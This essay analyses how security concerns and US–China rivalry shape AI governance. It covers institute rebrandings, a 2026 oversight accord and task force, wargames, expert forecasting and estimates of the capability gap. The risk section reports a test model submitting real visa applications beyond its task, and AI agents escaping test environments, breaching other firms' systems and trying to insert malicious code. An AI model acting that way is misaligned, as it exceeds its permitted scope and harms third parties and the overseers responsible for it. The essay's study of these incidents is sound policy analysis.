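# How national security and international relations shape the governance of AI risk

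## Why governments treat AI risk as a security matter

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, international agreements and company practices meant to secure the benefits of artificial intelligence without serious harm. Much of it is ordinary domestic regulation, such as rules on hiring software or personal data. A smaller part concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which governments have begun to treat much as they treat missiles or dangerous pathogens. They license exports, involve intelligence agencies in testing, and weigh each rule against what a rival state might do in the meantime. In the United States, the director of national intelligence now chairs the main federal task force on AI.

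### Four kinds of risk

The most familiar kind of AI risk is misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, gave a parliamentary committee the examples that worry governments most, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

An accident happens when a system or its set-up goes wrong without anyone intending harm. In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was testing a model whose task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

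Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they do not notice or cannot stop it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists recent cases in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped test environments, got into other companies' systems and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. In the best-known case, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The line between loss of control and an accident is blurry. The more serious fear is of a system so capable that its developer cannot stop it at all.

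AI could lead to conflict between states even if no criminal misuses it and no system malfunctions. A government that expects AI to give a rival a decisive military advantage might bomb the rival's data centres while it still can.

Police work and limits on access help against misuse, engineering and testing help against accidents and loss of control, and diplomacy helps against conflict. This difference in remedies underlies the distinction between AI safety, which is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend and stay under human control, and AI security, which is the work of stopping hostile people or states from stealing AI systems, misusing them or attacking with them. The two overlap in practice, since a well-sealed test environment both contains the model and keeps out intruders. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

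### Five concepts from security policy

Dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful uses. For example, a bank can use a model's ability to find software flaws to repair its systems, and a thief can use the same ability to break into them.

That sameness feeds the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another less safe, so both arm. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is an example. Under it, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, will use a secret benchmark to decide which new models count as frontier models. Washington can honestly call this defence, because it wants to know what a model could do to American networks before the public gets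 it. But a planner in Beijing may see an agency that breaks into foreign networks getting an early look at the best hacking tools. He then has a reason to want the same for China, and his counterparts in Washington will view his programme with the same suspicion.

Deterrence prevents an attack by convincing the attacker that he would lose more than he would gain. A government might warn that it will respond to an AI-run attack on its power grid as it would to a bombing. Such a threat works only if someone is deciding whether to attack and expects the victim to identify him. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the breach of Hugging Face, so a threat of retaliation would not have dissuaded anyone. Penalties can still make developers more careful beforehand, but they work more like product liability than nuclear strategy.

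Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. It comes from specialised chips, which officials can count and license. For instance, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. A thief who copies the file takes the product of an enormous investment and leaves the original in place. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. This suspicion explains why legislators discuss the computer security of private firms as a matter between states.

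### How international politics enters AI governance

Officials who fear falling behind are reluctant to slow their own developers down. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told a television interviewer in September 2026 that AI was a "national security issue" and that a pause would be a bad strategy because other countries would carry on (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Trump had stated the underlying assumption in an earlier order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which treats American leadership in AI as a source of national security and says regulatory barriers hinder that leadership.

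Clayton's argument is strongest against a pause by one country. It is much weaker against measures that impose little burden, such as prompt reporting of incidents, which Clayton himself now demands, and it does not apply to a pause that both rivals observe. Not everyone near the administration shares his view. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has backed the idea of a slowdown and told the heads of the AI companies to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission for it.

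Governments also treat chips and models as strategic assets to withhold from rivals and provide to friends. The Commerce Department presented the Gulf sales as a way to promote American dominance in AI, while US rules require licences to export advanced chips to China. Governments apply the same thinking to information about models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but declined to publish it.

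Some risks cross borders whatever governments want. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, while officials in California, OpenAI's home state, said the incident fell below the threshold of the state's mandatory reporting law. According to GovAI, neither set of rules ensured an independent investigation. A stricter law in one country would not protect it from agents that escape in another. This is the practical case for international agreements, and one reason even the United States and China decided in September 2026 to talk about AI.

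### From "safety" to "security"

Britain set up the world's first state-backed AI safety institute in November 2023. Kyle chose the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign ministers, to announce on 14 February 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute.

The rebranding did change some of the institute's work. It gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home office, the interior ministry, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* noted that the government also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Yet Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start (UKAuthority). The record supports them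 on loss of control, since the government's ministerial statement accepted that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people (Parallel Parliament, 2025). By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had become part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, but it still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

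The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected to a different part of the change, the testing body's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It argues that frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities, so a government that builds them into its defences may become less secure. The objection is fair, and renaming the testing body does not address it.

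In the United States, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, and served as industry's main point of contact for testing (NIST, 2025). But its emphasis changed. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes Lutnick's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

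Lutnick's test for the list was whether a risk was demonstrable. In mid-2025, people could show that a model helped with hacking, but the case for loss of control still rested mostly on argument and laboratory experiments. A year later, agents had broken into real companies, so loss of control met the test and belonged on the list.

Opinion on the American change was also split. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission under another name. Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because the secretary promised both to uphold national security standards and that those standards would not limit innovators.

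### "Super intelligence", the accord and the Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term keeps the statutory meaning of the old one for now, and that only Congress can change that meaning. The order does not imply that these systems are far beyond human ability, which is what "superintelligence" means in most writing on the subject. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition. CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

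The same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for problems including dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they identify. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a step away from the June order, under which the government was to examine models before release if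 companies agreed.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Clayton. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the charter gives it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. Michael is to design a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other incidents. The president's science advisers will report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of the models.

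The Force is under an intelligence chief, but its first case, Anthropic's visa applications, involved a model that had acted without instructions and no apparent foreign adversary. Clayton responded that developers are responsible for what their products do. The Force told companies that they must disclose incidents immediately, but Congress has passed no broad AI law to back that demand. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter raises the question of whether such reporting should become a legal duty. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress's authority.

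Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration presents model safety as a national security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy, and that this overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. There is evidence for his claim about secrecy. The NSA's benchmark is secret, the evaluation framework is unpublished, and the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) found that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office.

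The security framing may not be the whole explanation, though. CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It lost one director within days of hiring him in April and the next within months. With so little money and such turnover, it might publish little whatever it was called. Defenders of the closer tie to the White House say it could bring the centre influence and money. An official there gave a more mundane reason, trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to a report relayed by CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

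### The main actors

- In the United States, the White House sets policy through the Super Intelligence Force. Within the Commerce Department, CAISSI tests models and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. The NSA assesses frontier models, and the Pentagon uses them.
- In China, the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services for the public, the Ministry of Commerce runs the country's own export controls and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts talks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research bodies, deals with foreign testing institutes.
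- In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models and studies ways to reduce their risks.
- In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the Union's main AI law. National security remains with the member states.
- The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips on which they depend.

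## Deciding which questions international-relations and security experts can answer

The officials in these bodies take advice from engineers, intelligence analysts, diplomats and scholars of international relations (IR), the study of how states deal with one another. Most of these advisers will have an opinion on whether the United States should slow AI development, but each has studied only part of the problem, so it helps to separate the parts before asking any of them.

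### Sorting a question by what would settle it

1. State the question precisely enough that someone could later check the answer. "Slowing AI development" could mean delaying releases by three months or banning larger training runs for two years.
2. Break it up until each part depends mainly on one kind of evidence: an experiment on a model, a count of hardware, knowledge of a government's aims, or a judgement of value.
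3. Give each part to people who work with that kind of evidence.
4. Work out which part changes the final answer most, and spend most of the research effort there.

| Question | What would settle it | Who can answer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model help a novice make a biological weapon? | Experiment | Biologists, AI evaluators | Compare novices who have the model with novices who do not |
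| Can a developer keep a model inside a test environment? | Experiment | Computer scientists, security engineers | Attempt to break out under controlled conditions |
| How far do the best Chinese models trail the best American ones? | Experiment | AI evaluators | Run the same tests on both |
| How many advanced chips does China have? | Count of hardware | Hardware analysts, intelligence agencies | Sales and customs records, factory output, satellite images |
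| Would Beijing slow down if Washington did? | Knowledge of aims | China specialists, intelligence analysts | Party documents, interviews, past conduct |
| Would Beijing see American model testing as a threat? | Knowledge of aims | IR scholars, China specialists | Chinese military writing, comparison with earlier rivalries |
| Would allies keep to American chip rules that cost them sales? | Knowledge of aims | Political scientists, economists | Trade data, records of earlier sanctions |
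| Would the US Senate approve an AI treaty? | Knowledge of aims | Political scientists | Vote counts, interviews, surveys |
| Could inspectors detect a breach of an agreement? | Experiment and count | Engineers, arms-control specialists | Trial inspections |
| How much risk of catastrophe should a country accept to stay ahead? | Judgement of value | Citizens and their representatives | Public argument and votes |

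Political specialists can lead on four of these ten questions and work with engineers on the one about inspections. They have no special knowledge of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, though they often assume an answer when they give advice. No one's training gives them authority on the last question. A philosopher can point out what a position commits its holder to, but cannot choose for a country.

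### If the United States slowed AI development, would China overtake it?

Suppose "slowed" means a one-year halt to larger training runs in the United States, and "overtake" means that the best Chinese model beats the best American one on the same tests within two years.

The technical part is how far Chinese developers could catch up in that year. This depends on their chips, their engineers and how much they learn by copying American models. If they rely heavily on copying, an American halt would slow them too. AI researchers and hardware analysts can estimate this, and political scientists should use their estimate.

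Intelligence agencies have to find out what China is hiding, such as a secret programme or stolen model weights. RAND, an American research institute, tested how people cope with this kind of uncertainty in an exercise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the exercise. Players advising the US president learned from intelligence reports that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that an American company claimed to have reached AGI already and wanted government support. In both cases, the players had to judge whether the technical claims were true before they could decide what to do.

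The political part is whether Beijing would slow down too, carry on or speed up. A political scientist can help most here, especially one who reads Chinese and knows how the party makes decisions. Clayton's argument that other countries would carry on during a pause addresses only this part. A political scientist can also say whether Congress would keep a halt in place for a year, which affects whether Beijing would believe in it.

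The ethical question is whether the safety gained from a halt would justify the risk of a Chinese lead. Predd and colleagues found that players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. All the players had the same intelligence reports, so better reporting on China alone would not have resolved their disagreement.

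Simple arithmetic shows which disagreements matter. The figures here are only illustrative. Say engineers give China a 60% chance of overtaking if it carries on during the halt and a 10% chance if it halts too. If China specialists think Beijing is 80% likely to carry on, the overall chance is 0.8 × 60% plus 0.2 × 10%, which is 50%. If they think it is only 40% likely, the overall chance drops to 30%. But if the engineers revise their 60% down to 20%, China has only a 20% chance of overtaking even if Beijing is certain to carry on, so the disagreement about Beijing's intentions hardly matters.

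### Historical comparison and the nuclear analogy

Scholars who look to history for guidance on AI often turn to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for articles, preprints and reports in English, and sorted the works by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

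AI and nuclear technology both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, affect the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale. But governments built the bomb, whereas companies build AI and improve it far faster than governments negotiate. AI also spreads more easily, because software is easy to copy and hard to inspect. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what a nuclear weapon does, but governments have no such shared understanding of the danger from AI.

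Some of the works avoid the problem of software by treating chips as the equivalent of uranium, a physical input that governments can control. But Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that nuclear history has no direct parallel to the release of trained model weights.

The analogy is most useful for lessons about how governments behave. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. According to one interpretation that Hatz reports, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A rival has the same reason to reject an AI agreement that locks in the other side's lead, even though AI chips are very different from uranium. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz covers,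 draws another lesson from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. He argues that if secrecy failed even there, AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it at the end.

Hatz concludes that the nuclear analogy is valuable even where AI and nuclear technology differ, because it supplies concepts, helps identify what will fail and makes bold proposals respectable. I accept the warnings more readily than the bold proposals. Statesmen once discussed international control of atomic energy but did not adopt it, so the precedent shows only that such an idea can get a hearing. Hatz also included only works that set out to learn from the comparison, so her sample leans towards scholars who find it useful. And there has been only one nuclear age, so we cannot tell from history how often such a rivalry ends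 well.

### Human wargames

In a human wargame, people play governments or companies and react to one another's moves, while an organiser decides what each move achieves. Researchers have also run wargames with language models as players, which is relevant to their military use. The best-documented game about an AI race is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

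The players form four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort between lines of AI development. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen, and they can keep their choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power.

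Teams stole model weights or research secrets in game after game. Companies assured governments that they cared about safety but often neglected it internally. Blocs usually formed along national lines, and rivals often reached the most advanced level of AI at the same time. A losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required coordination, but players who had signed agreements commonly deceived one another.

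It is hard to say how much of this would happen in reality. The three people who ran the games had also helped design them, and they wrote up the results with a colleague who led the discussion of what they had learned. They filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came by word of mouth from circles interested in AI risk. Twenty-one games took place in Britain and seven in the United States, eight were fully remote, and no in-person game took place in China. One finding was that China generally reduced risk more consistently and rationally than the United States. This is evidence of how these players and facilitators imagine China, but only weak evidence of how the Chinese government would behave.

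The findings on theft and neglected safety are more reliable, because many of the players already cared about AI risk and still cut corners on safety. But the game had victory conditions, which may have encouraged them to do so.

RAND's exercises are shorter and focus on a single crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs in which players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the president's senior security advisers. RAND's AI centre has run hundreds of such simulations for policymakers, companies, academics and foreign partners, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. Girven, who writes about the series for RAND, says the purpose is preparedness rather than prediction.

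That is the right standard, and the exercises do well by it, because even an unlikely crisis can expose a missing capability. Players in the Two Moonshots scenario found they wanted a government team that could quickly assess whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a biological scenario led to a list of needs that included better disease surveillance and early warning, as well as monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread.

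*It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, relays a complaint that the armed services have no standard training for people who design wargames. It adds that outsiders often cannot tell who paid for a game, which casts doubt on its objectivity. In contrast, RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) lists donors including Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, and states that donors have no influence over findings. Some of these donors also fund work on AI safety, which readers can take into account when judging the paper.

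### Formal models, surveys and country expertise

A formal model reduces a rivalry to a few players, their options and their payoffs, so that researchers can work out what each player would do. For example, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and proliferation to a model of the AGI race could create conditions for cooperation. Formal models are good for finding arguments that do not follow from their own assumptions. They cannot show whether Chinese or American leaders value the outcomes as the model assumes, so that question also requires people who study those leaders.

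Surveys are a good way to learn what voters, officials or AI researchers think, and repeated surveys can show how opinions change. They are a poor guide to what a government will do in a crisis, when a few people decide under pressure. Respondents in an authoritarian state may also give the answer they consider safe.

Country specialists know the language, institutions and people, so they can tell an official policy from a slogan, which a formal model cannot do. But they have no access to secret decisions, and their knowledge of a government's past behavior may mislead them when AI changes that government's incentives. According to the Long Now Foundation, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring experts' forecasts, thought that regional experts had been the most accurate about the Iraq War. This is only his opinion about one case, but it is some evidence because his own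 research is so unflattering to experts.

### The record of expert forecasts

Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years. By the end of the study in 2003, he had analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each expert rated three possible outcomes of an event, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position at the next election. The ratings had to add up to ten, so Tetlock could compare the experts' confidence with what happened.

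Philip Tetlock's main finding was that experts were seriously overconfident, as he told an interviewer in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. Their accuracy also varied with their style of thinking. Tetlock called experts who explain most things with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who draw on many ideas and qualify their conclusions foxes. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the predictions of the best foxes explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, and those of the worst hedgehogs less than 7%. Hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them.

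Tetlock's experts were not forecasting AI, and there is little reason to expect better results on it. Unlike an election, "China overtakes" may have no date or clear result. An official can still use his findings by asking advisers for probabilities instead of "likely" or "inevitable", keeping a record, and preferring advisers who say what would change their minds. She can also test how much overconfidence would matter. In the illustration above, an adviser's 90% confidence that Beijing would carry on implies a 55% chance that China overtakes. If that confidence should have been only 70%, the chance is 45%. Tetlock's later work for the US intelligence community was more encouraging, suggesting that organisations can identify good forecasters and train them.

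### Old theories, new technology

In *AI Technologies and International Relations*, published in 2024 in the journal of the British defence institute RUSI, Bode asked whether AI requires new theories of international relations. Bode reviewed the existing scholarship and found four established themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Most of this work applies familiar concepts such as the security dilemma. Strategic scholars especially tend to see little need for new ideas, and treat technology either as a neutral tool or as a force that develops by its own logic.

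Newer work departs from this in three ways. Some scholars study how social and political choices shape the technology itself. Others argue that the picture of an AI arms race hides chances to cooperate. A third group looks beyond the great powers to technology companies and the Global South. Bode is especially concerned about the companies, because governments assume their representatives have the necessary knowledge and invite them onto expert boards at the expense of people with other kinds of expertise.

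*Analytical Frameworks and the Geopolitics of AI* (Payne, Watts and colleagues 2024) also asks whether the excitement about AI will fade. Tom Watts recommends caution in his contribution, *Why International Relations Scholars Should Approach AI with Caution*. There are good reasons for it. Some scholars of military innovation, in Bode's account, doubt that AI gives armed forces the large advantages that others expect, and the poor forecasts of Tetlock's hedgehogs are a reason to distrust any grand theory of how AI will remake world politics. But caution can become complacency when a speculative risk becomes real as quickly as loss of control did. Burton's *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines* makes the more useful argument that the old theories still help, but scholars also have to learn from other fields.

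In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, but that it relies on each side being able to verify that the other keeps its word. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Nobody has a comparable instrument for finding out whether a military AI system will behave dangerously, so Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in developing one.

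The paper is right that AI researchers should lead in developing tests of AI abilities. Diplomats cannot usefully limit an ability that nobody can define or measure, and IR scholars will not invent the test. The case for letting AI researchers lead beyond that is weaker, and some of the paper's own examples count against it. The United States and Russia had decades of practice in checking each other's nuclear forces, yet New START, their treaty limiting nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because the science has many legitimate uses and partly because governments could not agree. Bode's concern applies here too, because many leading AI researchers work for companies that an agreement would restrict.

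Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to work with arms-control specialists, which suggests a sensible division of labour. If Washington and Beijing consider a limit on military training runs, engineers should find out whether an inspector could tell such a run from civilian work. China specialists should judge whether Beijing would let the inspector in. Elected politicians should decide how much of its own secrecy Washington gives up in return.

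## Judging how close the race is and what it does to safety

Officials need to know how far ahead the United States is before they decide whether it can safely slow down. They can compare the chips each country's developers use, the test results of their models, and how widely people have adopted those models. These comparisons give very different impressions, and none converts directly into a number of months that a government could safely give up.

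### Chips held and chips made

Analysts estimate each country's computing power by adding up the AI chips its developers own or rent, adjusting for the speed of each type. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the top American developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad.

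Each further step in a model's ability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so 16 times the compute does not make a model 16 times better. IFP estimates from past trends that this advantage should by itself put American developers about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. By that estimate, American developers who gave up half their compute would lose about three months of their lead.

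The main weakness of such counts is that they can miss hidden chips. According to an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the White House claimed that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of mid-2026, on banned American chips in Thailand. If the claim is true, a count of only the chips inside China would have missed the ones used to train that model.

The specifications of Chinese-made chips can make China look closer to the United States than it is. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, describes the software for these chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, so a Chinese chip that matches a Western one on paper is less useful in practice. AI Futures Project's forecast *Why America Wins* adds that Huawei has relied on wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and that its domestic alternative, SMIC, has lower yields. Qian's *Why the US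 May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* points out that China's often-cited advantage in electricity cannot make up for missing chips, and that industry uses nearly two-thirds of the power China generates, which is about twice the US total.

### Turning test scores into months

The usual way to measure a gap between models is to find the American model that a Chinese model matches and count the months between their release dates. Deciding what counts as a match is the hard part when each model is better at some things than others.

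The US testing centre, which was still called CAISI when it ran these tests, borrows a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success rises from 0 towards 1 as θ − δ increases. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale that CAISI (2026) used for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds are roughly 13 times as high. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

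CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The tests DeepSeek chose to publish implied a gap of about two months, although DeepSeek conceded three to six in its own technical paper, as CFR noted. I trust CAISI's estimate more because it committed to its tests before it saw the results, and some of the tests were private, so no developer could have trained for those.

The choice of tests matters just as much in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, this Chinese model scored 98% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 95%, both too close to full marks to show which model is better. On a private test that involves rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

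This is also why percentages are a poor measure of the gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record. That could mean a few weeks of progress or a year, depending on how hard the remaining tasks are. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build an online coffee shop, and most of them got everything working. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. This result would help a shopkeeper choose a model, but it is of little use to a defence planner.

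Cyber tests are closer to what worries governments. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports testing models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, including a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone may download, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the corporate network. Open-weight models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

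The British and American institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, the best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

| Estimate | Lag | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
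| Epoch AI: Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Models that developers use internally before release |
| Epoch AI: open-weight models behind closed ones since January 2026 | 4 months on average | The developer's country |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*: GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Abilities other than cyber |
| UK AISI: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks | 4–7 months | Other abilities; networks with active defenders |
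| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months | Cost; unreleased models |
| CAISI: GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber | Unreleased models |

The American lead is probably larger than these figures suggest, because American developers often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese developers tend to rush to release theirs. The ChinaTalk article adds two months to the lead to account for this, but describes the figure as a personal estimate.

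scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two ways to measure the gap. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the United States had a model as good as China's best today, and the forward-looking gap is how long China will need to match today's best American model. The published figures are backward-looking. If Chinese developers are losing access to chips and to American models, the forward-looking gap will be longer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that it could reach nine months.

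### Who uses the models

China looks strongest in adoption. Airbnb, DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase all run Chinese models on local servers. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Its founder told Businessweek that he would use Anthropic's models if cost were no problem. By September 2025, CAISI had found that downloads of DeepSeek's models were up by nearly 1,000% since January.

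Downloads are free, so they are weak evidence of income or ability. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Rogelberg's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026) reports Stanford University's finding that China also leads in AI patents, publications and industrial robots. These are good measures of whether AI will make Chinese factories more productive, but poor evidence of which country will first build a model that can disable a power grid.

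### A one-year halt against a four-month lead

Suppose American developers have a four-month lead and stop improving their best models for a year, while Chinese developers carry on. By simple subtraction, China would draw level after four months and finish the year eight months ahead. If the Americans only slowed to half speed, they would lose six months of progress and finish two months behind.

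But for a contest between countries, Epoch AI's average of seven months is a better starting point than four months, which is its average gap between open-weight and closed models. Some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and some American models are open, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model tomorrow, the gap between open and closed models would vanish without any Chinese progress. The open-weight gap measures how long defenders have before criminals can download capabilities that only a few companies control today.

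Subtraction also assumes that Chinese developers would move as fast with nobody to follow, though much of their speed comes from following. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. Similarly, several developers followed OpenAI after it released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. A follower knows which ideas work and can buy last year's training material at a fraction of the price. It can also use distillation, or training its model on the leader's answers. IFP estimates that distillation alone gains China about 6.5 months.

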